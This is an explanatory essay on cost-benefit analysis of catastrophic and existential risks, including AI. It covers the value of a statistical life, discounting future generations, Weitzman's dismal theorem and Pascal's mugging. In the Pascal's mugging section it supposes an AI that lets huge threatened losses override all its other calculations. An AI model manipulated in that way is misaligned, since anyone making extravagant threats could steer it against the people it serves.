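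Catastrophe bonds could supply a probability more directly. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a one-year bond pays 2 percentage points more than a safe investment and investors expect the same average return from both, they must think the chance of disaster is about 2%. In practice, investors want extra return for taking the risk, so their actual estimate would be lower. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI, with higher interest charges for developers that have worse safety practices. The method works only for disasters that leave a functioning bond market, so it could not be used to estimate the chance of human extinction.

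### Forecasting new physics

None of these surveys included a question about the probability that AI will discover new physics and that someone will turn it into a weapon. The nearest category in the Delphi study combines malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so that probability cannot be derived from the category's 21% average.

An estimate based on past discoveries depends on which cases are counted. If the neutron counts as new physics, one such discovery has led to a weapon of mass killing since 1900, a rate of just under 1% a year. Starting the count in 1947, with the pion, gives a rate of zero, because no particle discovered after the pion has been put to practical use. Neither count covers a period in which AI did much of the research.

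Deduction is more useful here than for AI catastrophes in general. Carroll's argument that unknown forces are too weak to matter in ordinary materials rests on a tested theory, so a forecaster has good reason to choose a very low probability. The forecaster must still estimate that probability, which depends mostly on the chance that the argument is wrong.

Insurers could estimate the cost of losing a city, whatever destroyed it. But the scenario writers could not tell them how the weapon would work, and without a mechanism an underwriter cannot judge how likely the weapon is or which precautions would stop it.

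Forecasters could be more useful if they asked only about the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones when the question has a clear answer. For example, forecasters could ask whether physicists will have confirmed a new particle or force predicted by an AI by 2035. A weapon that depends on such a discovery cannot be more likely than the discovery. If good forecasters gave the discovery a 2% chance, the chance of the weapon by that date would be at most 2%, and nobody would have to guess at the later steps.

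An estimate below the ceiling has to be multiplied by the probabilities of those later steps, which is easy to get wrong. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming six hurdles and a 50% chance of clearing each. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how the hurdles were connected, since a candidate strong enough to clear the early ones was likely to clear the rest. An 80% chance at each hurdle would have given Trump a 26% chance of the nomination. The steps from a discovery to a weapon may be connected in the same way, because an AI able to find a new force would probably also be good at designing a device that used it.

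## Why can a small chance of catastrophe justify large costs?

A tiny cut in a risk can be worth a great deal if everyone faces that risk. Suppose that a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, faces a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill its whole population, and that a policy would reduce this chance by a tenth. The risk falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, a drop of 1 in 10,000 for each person, so the policy saves

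340,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 34,000 expected lives.

At $10 million per life, that is worth $340 billion, or $1,000 per person. The government should adopt the policy if it costs less than this, for the same reason it puts up crash barriers or limits air pollution. The calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born, so a person can accept it without any view about the far future.

### The value of a statistical life

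The $10 million figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys, from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, and from what people spend on safety products such as smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the 2025 value, 34,000 lives are worth $483 billion.

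Economists disagree about how large a risk this price can be applied to. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculated what the standard theory implies for someone with $60,000. That person would pay $990 to lower the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, a little over $9,000 to lower it by 1 in 1,000, and more than $48,000 to lower it by 1 in 100. Hammitt finds the last figure implausible, since American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year on everything. For larger risks, people can't afford the price. Pricing certain extinction at $10 million for each of 340 million people gives $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year. The $340 billion policy avoids this problem because it changes each person's risk by only 1 in 10,000, the sort of change the estimates come from.

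The judge Richard Posner, writing about particle colliders, used a lower value of life for very small probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* argues instead that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. It multiplies a standard value of $5 million per life by a world population of 6.8 billion to get $34 quadrillion, so even a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth would count as a cost of $34 billion. Hammitt's point does not justify Posner's lower value, because the standard price becomes doubtful for large changes in risk and Posner was discounting tiny ones.

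The standard value of a statistical life may also be too low for extinction. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work expects family, friends and country to survive a fatal fall. Hammitt notes that people may pay more to avoid risks they find dreadful, unfamiliar or catastrophic. On the other hand, governments do not always spend $10 million to save a life. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, criticizes them for using the figure only for certain purposes, and inconsistently.

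### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same reasoning to measures the US government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% chance of such an event within a century and about 1.85% within a decade. Their programme would cost up to $400 billion over ten years and include vaccines, protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.

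They assume that it would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk would fall by at least 0.055 points, which saves

330,000,000 × 0.055% = 181,500 expected lives.

At $7 million each, the lowest official value, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth

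$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

today, comfortably more than the cost. About 80% of it would go to Americans who are already alive.

The result depends most on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend that number, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think it would, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. But this is a judgement, and the programme's costs would exceed its benefits if the true figure were below about 0.06. The result also depends on how much the government would pay for each healthy year of life. At $100,000, a figure some medical analysts would use, the benefit would be $412 billion, only just more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts often cite, the benefit would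 be less than the cost.

Pandemic measures make up most of the budget, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. This helps the case for the programme, but the best-supported part is also the least speculative.

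### Spending on AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or the danger ends permanently. The main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction without any safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The main case also values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every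 year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. The result depends most on how effective the spending is and how large the risk is. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in the main case, or the risk were 0.1%, the best amount would be zero.

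These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. With GDP of $85,000 per person, 15.8% comes to about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one when comparing it with the value of a life, which is measured in years of consumption. With this corrected, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Some spending is worthwhile if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at 5% the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety.

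Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, with a 1% risk of doom from AI, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate that risk. It concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk completely. The amount worth paying for complete safety is the most anyone should pay, and it is little guide to the value of a research programme that might remove a hundredth of the risk.

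Costs can also include the benefits a country gives up. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the outset. People who care a lot about getting richer would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. With more realistic attitudes to risk, the limit drops to 2% or less, because a person who is already comfortable gains little from more consumption. If the same AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept about a 25% chance, since dying from AI is little different to them from dying of cancer.

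A policy that slows research could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. About 3 million Americans die each year, so a one-year delay to an advance that would have cut deaths by 1% would lead to about 30,000 more deaths, nearly as many as the $340 billion policy prevents.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

*High risk, low reward* recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, even though most of the deaths happen in both, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

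In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to count those lives. If the 10¹³ or so stars in our supercluster of galaxies could each support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

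A later and more cautious estimate of Bostrom's leaves out space travel. Like Kent's estimate for colliders, it assumes that humanity lasts another billion years, but with only one billion people alive at a time. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, and a policy that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save

1/10,000 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹²,

or a trillion expected lives. The same policy saves about 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive now, so counting the future makes it more than a million times as valuable.

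Discounting can undo nearly all of this. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives amount to 10 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, a life that begins t years from now counts as 1/1.03ᵗ of a life today, and the whole series adds up to about

10,000,000 / 0.03 ≈ 330 million lives.

At a discount rate of 3%, a billion years of humanity counts for slightly fewer people than now live in the United States. At 1% the total is about a billion people, and at 7% about 140 million. The choice of rate matters much less over the ten years in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, where using 3% instead of 7% only raises the benefit from $646 billion to about $945 billion.

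Governments have good reason to discount future money, because they could invest money now and have more later. That reason does not carry over easily to lives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today is as bad as about 7 trillion deaths a thousand years from now, which few people would defend. Utilitarians generally reject discounting lives just because they are far in the future. But people can doubt Bostrom's conclusion without discounting. Some think that extinction is bad only for those it kills and that failing to create a happy person wrongs no one. Bostrom grants that on this view, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, unless human life could be drastically extended. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outweigh every other cause.

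Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their budgets on the argument from future generations. If losing the future is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by living people is worth a minuscule cut in risk. A government that accepted this could end up taking money from pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, which voters would not tolerate. Shulman and Thornley would instead let the government spend what citizens are willing to give for the distant future. Collecting $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough for some large refuges. Shulman and Thornley expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify most of the best measures anyway.

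### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully. But he objects in *High risk, low reward* that the people who worry most about extinction have the least reason to expect a long future, because humanity would still have to face the next danger after surviving one.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected number of future centuries is then

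0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

Now suppose that people halve the risk in the present century, to 10%, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries, made up of this one and the 4 expected after it. The chance of surviving rises from 80% to 90%, so the gain is

(0.9 − 0.8) × 5 = 0.5 centuries.

If the risk is only 2% in every century, surviving this one is worth 50 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 98% to 99%, and the gain is

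(0.99 − 0.98) × 50 = 0.5 centuries.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life in both cases, but a cut of a fixed size, such as one percentage point, is worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world. So people who argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value because extinction is likely are using a premise that weakens their conclusion.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) reduces Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to about 4 billion by assuming a risk of 20% per century. A policy that lowers this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 then saves about half a million lives instead of a trillion. Thorstad adds that for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. People alive today can do little to reduce risks in the far future.

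The assumed future population is another weak point. Fertility is falling almost everywhere, and Thorstad cites a projection that if fertility settles at around 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is several times the number alive now, but far below 10¹⁶.

The best reply is that the risk may not stay high. Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long. Thorstad finds little evidence that humanity will soon become wise or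 rich enough to make itself so safe, but leaves open whether AI could end the danger.

Thorstad's critics answer that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that even a 0.001% risk per thousand years would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a billion years. But suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving this century would secure all 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 would then save

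1% × 1/10,000 × 10¹⁶ = 10 billion

expected lives, which is more than the present population. This is valid arithmetic, though almost all of the value now comes from the 1%, which nobody can check. People who let such products decide everything are also heading towards fanaticism.

Thorstad's argument does not weaken the case for the $340 billion policy or for Shulman and Thornley's programme, since neither case relies on benefits to future generations. But his argument makes it much harder to claim that those benefits justify spending that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

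### How much a policy lowers the risk

A policy's worth depends on how much it reduces a risk, and the size of the risk only limits how large that reduction can be. In a country of 340 million people, halving a 0.1% risk of extinction would justify spending up to $1.7 trillion, while a 10% risk that nobody can reduce would not justify any spending on prevention. Debates about AI have produced many estimates of the chance of doom, but very few of how much any particular measure would change it.

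This is a serious problem for a danger as indefinite as a weapon based on new physics. Suppose, generously, that such a weapon has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that officials can think of 100 possible measures, each costing $10 billion, and that exactly one of them would cut the risk by a tenth. If they knew which one, they could buy $340 billion of safety for $10 billion. If they have to choose at random, the expected benefit is

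1/100 × $340 billion = $3.4 billion,

about a third of the price. Buying all 100 would cost $1 trillion, which is also about three times the benefit.

Research looks better in this example. A study certain to identify the right measure would be worth up to $330 billion, and one with a 1% chance of doing so would be worth up to $3.3 billion. But these values shrink with the risk, and Carroll's argument about unknown forces suggests a risk far below 0.1%. If the risk were one in a million, the right measure would save an expected 34 lives, worth $340 million. Officials should then not spend $10 billion on it, even if they knew which measure was right.

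A measure can also make things worse. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection technology, which Ord and others think people would be more likely to use to send an asteroid towards the Earth, by accident or design, than to deflect one. Restrictions on AI research in physics might likewise push the work into secret military laboratories. If a measure has a 60% chance of cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut is only a fiftieth of the risk. The benefit falls from $340 billion to $68 billion, and it disappears if the odds are even.

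Officials can avoid much of this guesswork when a measure is already worth its cost for protecting against a better-understood danger. Suppose stronger security at AI companies is worth its cost because it keeps criminals from stealing systems that could help them make a virus. If the same security also keeps a discovery in physics out of the wrong hands, the country gets that protection at no extra cost, and nobody has to estimate how likely the discovery was.

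## Does cost-benefit analysis fail when losses have no known limit?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up expected losses, and the total is useful only if it approaches a finite value as analysts include rarer and worse outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some catastrophes it does not, a result he called the dismal theorem. He developed the theorem for climate change but listed "runaway computer systems" among the half-dozen or so other dangers to which it might apply.

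### How the theorem works

Weitzman compares the present with a time about two centuries ahead. Let consumption per person be 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage. Economists usually assume that losses hurt more when people are already poor, and a standard formula for wellbeing with this property is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where η (the Greek letter eta) measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value, which gives U = −1/C. A fall in consumption from 1 to 1/2 then costs one unit of wellbeing, a fall from 1/2 to 1/4 costs two, and a fall from 1/4 to 1/8 costs four. As consumption approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

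Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If analysts know its standard deviation s, which measures how widely outcomes spread, extreme falls in C are rare enough that the expected loss is finite. But they have to infer s from limited observations, few of them extreme, so they must average over all the values s might have.

This averaging makes disasters much more likely. If s is certainly 1, the logarithm has about a 1 in a billion chance of falling 6 below its average. If there is a 1% chance that s is really 3, the same fall is only two standard deviations away in that case, and has a 2.3% chance of happening. The overall chance is then about

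1% × 2.3% = 0.023%,

or 1 in 4,400.

Weitzman sets no upper limit on s. The average is then a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a fall of size y shrinks only as fast as 1/yᵐ. More observations make m larger, but the harm from the fall grows like eʸ, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected loss is therefore infinite, however much data analysts collect.

### The race in the tail

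In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) asks whether probabilities fall faster than damage rises as warming becomes more extreme. He compares a thin-tailed normal distribution with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The table adds a made-up rule that damage grows with the fourth power of warming, with damage at 3°C set to 1.

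| Warming of at least | Damage | Thin-tailed probability | Probability × damage | Heavy-tailed probability | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 6°C | 16 | 1.9% | 0.3 | 6.4% | 1.0 |
| 8°C | 51 | 0.028% | 0.014 | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 10°C | 123 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.00008 | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| 12°C | 256 | 1 in 4 billion | 0.00000006 | 0.8% | 2.1 |

(Weitzman prints 0.3% for the thin-tailed probability at 8°C, apparently a misprint.)

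An analyst using the thin tail could ignore everything above 8°C with almost no effect on the result, but the worst outcomes matter most if the tail is heavy. The two distributions give similar probabilities for moderate warming, so evidence about it can't show which is right.

A heavy tail alone does not make cost-benefit analysis fail. If damage grew only with the square of warming, the last column would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13, and probability would shrink faster than damage grew. Weitzman accepts this, but objects that standard climate models assume, without evidence, that high temperatures do only mild damage. In one well-known model, 10°C of warming costs 19% of world output. If that loss came two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9% over the intervening years. Yet he cites research suggesting that at 11 or 12°C of warming, more than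 half of today's population would live in places where the heat could sometimes kill people within about six hours.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, thinks the theorem depends on special conditions. One is that wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that people could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, they should pay however unlikely the impact was, but no society behaves this way. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, which describes an earlier version of the critique, gives the chance of impact as 1 in 100 billion.

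The other condition is a heavy enough tail. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of the sample. But the probability of a disaster shrank quickly with its size, following a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the worst cases. With η = 2, the expected loss is infinite only if the exponent is 1 or less. However, these disasters struck single countries while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once.

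Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policy. A danger may have an infinite expected loss, but if no measure can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures.

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) suggests a practical test, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. Planners first calculate the safe distance considering only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance levels off, they can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, no best distance exists. Nordhaus concludes that there is "no universal rule" for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

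### Weitzman's reply and the cap on losses

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount. Analysts can always get a finite answer by capping the loss, but the answer depends on the cap they choose.

His original paper shows how. Suppose that society values avoiding its own destruction at λ (lambda) years of consumption per person. Setting λ at 100 roughly matches the usual value of a statistical life, but the end of civilisation might deserve a much higher figure. With η = 2, the share of one year's consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of destruction is

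qλ / (1 + qλ).

For a 0.5% risk, a cap of 100 gives 33% of consumption, a cap of 1,000 gives 83%, and a cap of 10,000 gives 98%. No experiment or survey can establish which cap is right.

In the asteroid example, where the risk is 1 in 100 billion, the same formula with a cap of 1,000 implies that people would give up about one hundred-millionth of their consumption. If the world consumes $100 trillion a year, that comes to $1 million rather than $10 trillion. The cap removes the most absurd result, but it still leaves a wide range of answers for risks that are small without being minute.

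Nordhaus had also warned that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible disasters. Weitzman calls this guilt by association. He says each serious potential disaster may deserve its own rough estimate, but the existence of several is no reason to ignore any one of them.

He also argues that a policymaker who thinks the thin-tailed and heavy-tailed models are equally likely to be right should lean towards the heavy-tailed one, because wrongly rejecting it would do more harm. He compares this to a homeowner whose equally credible advisers disagree about whether to buy fire insurance. This reasoning works for houses because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. Without such data, a policymaker who follows his argument gives the most influence to whoever proposes the heaviest tail.

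### Which assumptions carry the result?

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), the economist Antony Millner tests the assumptions one at a time and finds that the heavy tail comes from the distribution Weitzman assumed for s before seeing any data. To express complete ignorance, Weitzman chose a distribution that stays the same whatever units people measure in. Another standard method gives an exponential distribution, in which large values of s are much less likely, and Millner says this would thin the tail. The expected loss in the bell-curve example would still be infinite, because with η = 2 the loss for a given s grows like e^(s²/2), faster than the exponential distribution shrinks. A firm upper limit on s would make the expected loss finite.

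Some critics accept the theorem but deny that it matters for policy. Strictly, the theorem concerns how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. The first unit may be infinitely valuable simply because it prevents consumption from reaching zero, and later units are worth much less. A store of food that guaranteed 1% of today's consumption would limit the loss to 99 units of wellbeing. Millner replies that nobody can guarantee such a transfer to a world during a catastrophe.

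He then extends the theorem to policies whose effects are uncertain. Suppose that the probability of each extra degree of warming falls like 1/Tᵍ, where T is the warming, and that consumption falls like 1/Tᵞ. The expected loss is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

In the table, g is about 4. With η = 2, damage that grows with the square of warming passes the test, because 4 is more than 3. Damage that grows with the fourth power fails, because 4 is less than 5. Millner also considers a heavier tail from climate research, with g = 2. The loss is then infinite unless η is below 1.5, even if damage grows only with the square of warming.

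Millner points out that a limit on warming wouldn't fix the standard analysis. Physics may rule out unlimited warming within any fixed period, since the oceans take a long time to heat up, but consumption would reach zero well before the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. Under the usual formula, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite if η is 1 or more, whatever the shape of the tail.

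The formula for wellbeing therefore matters more than the statistics. Millner shows that a slightly different formula, which stays finite at zero consumption, gives finite answers even with heavy tails. Choosing a formula means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society, which is partly an ethical question. Adding up individual preferences may not settle that question, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total even if they are a tiny minority. The usual formula also ignores changes in population size, a serious omission when the catastrophe would kill people.

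### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other dangers on his list because people know more about the others. Astronomers have counted asteroids. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred during evolution, which he took as evidence that modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Carroll's argument about unknown forces provides similar prior knowledge about new-physics weapons. Nobody has comparable knowledge about advanced AI in general, so it fits Weitzman's theorem better than those weapons do.

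Even so, the climate model works poorly for a weapon that nobody has invented. Scientists can measure warming and try to estimate its probability distribution. A new-physics weapon is either possible or impossible, so analysts have one unknown probability and no distribution whose tail they could fit. The formula qλ / (1 + qλ) still applies, but the theorem adds little to it.

If only living people count, extinction caps the possible loss at the death of everyone alive. Counting future people raises that cap enormously, so for AI, much of the argument about where to set the cap repeats the argument about future generations.

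Weitzman doubts that people can safely wait for more evidence about the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long. About 70% of the increase above pre-industrial levels would remain a century after all emissions stopped, and 40% after a thousand years. AI developers can learn faster, since they can test a system in days and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. But each new system may behave differently from the last, so earlier tests may be a poor guide to it, and no one can withdraw a discovery once it has spread. Nordhaus, quoted in Reason, similarly says of strangelets that learning the physicists were wrong would be useless a microsecond before the catastrophe.

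Caution can also lead to catastrophe. *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* (Baum, 2014) discusses technologies that promise great benefits but might destroy civilisation. Suppose that developing an AI system would create a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation, but would also prevent a pandemic that has a 0.3% chance of doing the same. If the loss is unlimited, developing the system and banning it both have infinite expected losses, and the theorem gives no way to rank them. If the loss is capped, development has the lower expected loss wherever the cap is set, because both options risk the same loss. The decision then depends on the two probabilities, which nobody can estimate well.

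### Several catastrophes at once

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that applying cost-benefit analysis to each danger separately can mislead even when every loss is finite. In their model, each catastrophe permanently lowers consumption, and society can remove a danger by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever.

Suppose that society faces four such dangers and η is 2. It would give up 20% of consumption to remove any one of them by itself, but each would cost only 15% to remove. Every project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, removing n of the dangers leaves people as well off as if their consumption had been multiplied by

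(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85ⁿ.

The 0.25 is the benefit of removing one danger (0.2/0.8), and 0.85 is the share of consumption left after paying for one project. The result is 1.063 for one project, 1.084 for two, 1.075 for three and 1.044 for four. It is highest for two, so society should remove two dangers and live with the others. With two gone, people expect a richer future, so a further loss would hurt them less, but a third project would still take 15% of their remaining consumption.

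A speculative danger has to be weighed against the others in the same way. If society has already removed two of the others, spending 1% of consumption on a programme against a new-physics weapon is worthwhile only if people would have paid about 1.5% to remove that danger alone. Anyone who assigns the weapon an unlimited expected loss would rank it first regardless, and would have to do the same for every other danger whose losses have no agreed limit.

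## Must tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate every choice?

A danger can outweigh every other concern even if its expected loss is finite. Capping losses removes the infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem, but a tiny probability multiplied by a high enough cap can still exceed any good that a government could do with certainty. People who choose on this basis accept fanaticism, which some philosophers call recklessness. This is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Few people like this view, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid.

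The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because any chance of eternal happiness is worth more than the finite pleasures a believer gives up. Critics often answer that many other gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. If all these gods offer infinite rewards, Pascal's argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

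### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) replaced infinity with a very large finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far too large to picture.

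The problem remains even for someone who doubts the threat. Suppose a careful reasoner penalises complicated claims, halving a claim's probability for every extra binary digit it takes to state. Adding an arrow to the number of victims takes only a few digits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while raising the number of victims by an incomparably larger one. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would hardly change the number. Most people would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the formula would let such threats override everything else in its calculations.

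Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, so the mugger offers 20,000. Pascal sensibly answers that a payment of 20,000 is much less likely than a payment of 100. The mugger then claims magical powers that can supply any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. The expected gain is

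10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger named the reward only after hearing Pascal's probability, so he would have promised more if Pascal had given a lower one.

Pascal could avoid ever paying the mugger by giving any promise of N happy days a probability below 1/N. But Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that anyone who penalized large promises this severely would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and made a giant silhouette appear. A milder version of Pascal's first answer is still sensible, because people who make larger promises are usually less likely to keep them.

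### Fifty thousand trades

The problem can arise without muggers or magic. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after n trades the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

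| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory ranks any chance of a large enough finite payoff, however small the chance, above any sure good. Under a timid theory, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a certain slight drop in probability. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

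The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. It starts with a sure payoff. Unless the theory is timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight cut in probability, and a finite number of these cuts can bring the probability from 100% down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. The proof does not assume that people should maximise expected value, so rejecting that rule is not enough to avoid the problem.

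Giving up transitivity has an obvious drawback. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, but poorer. Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the other two options.

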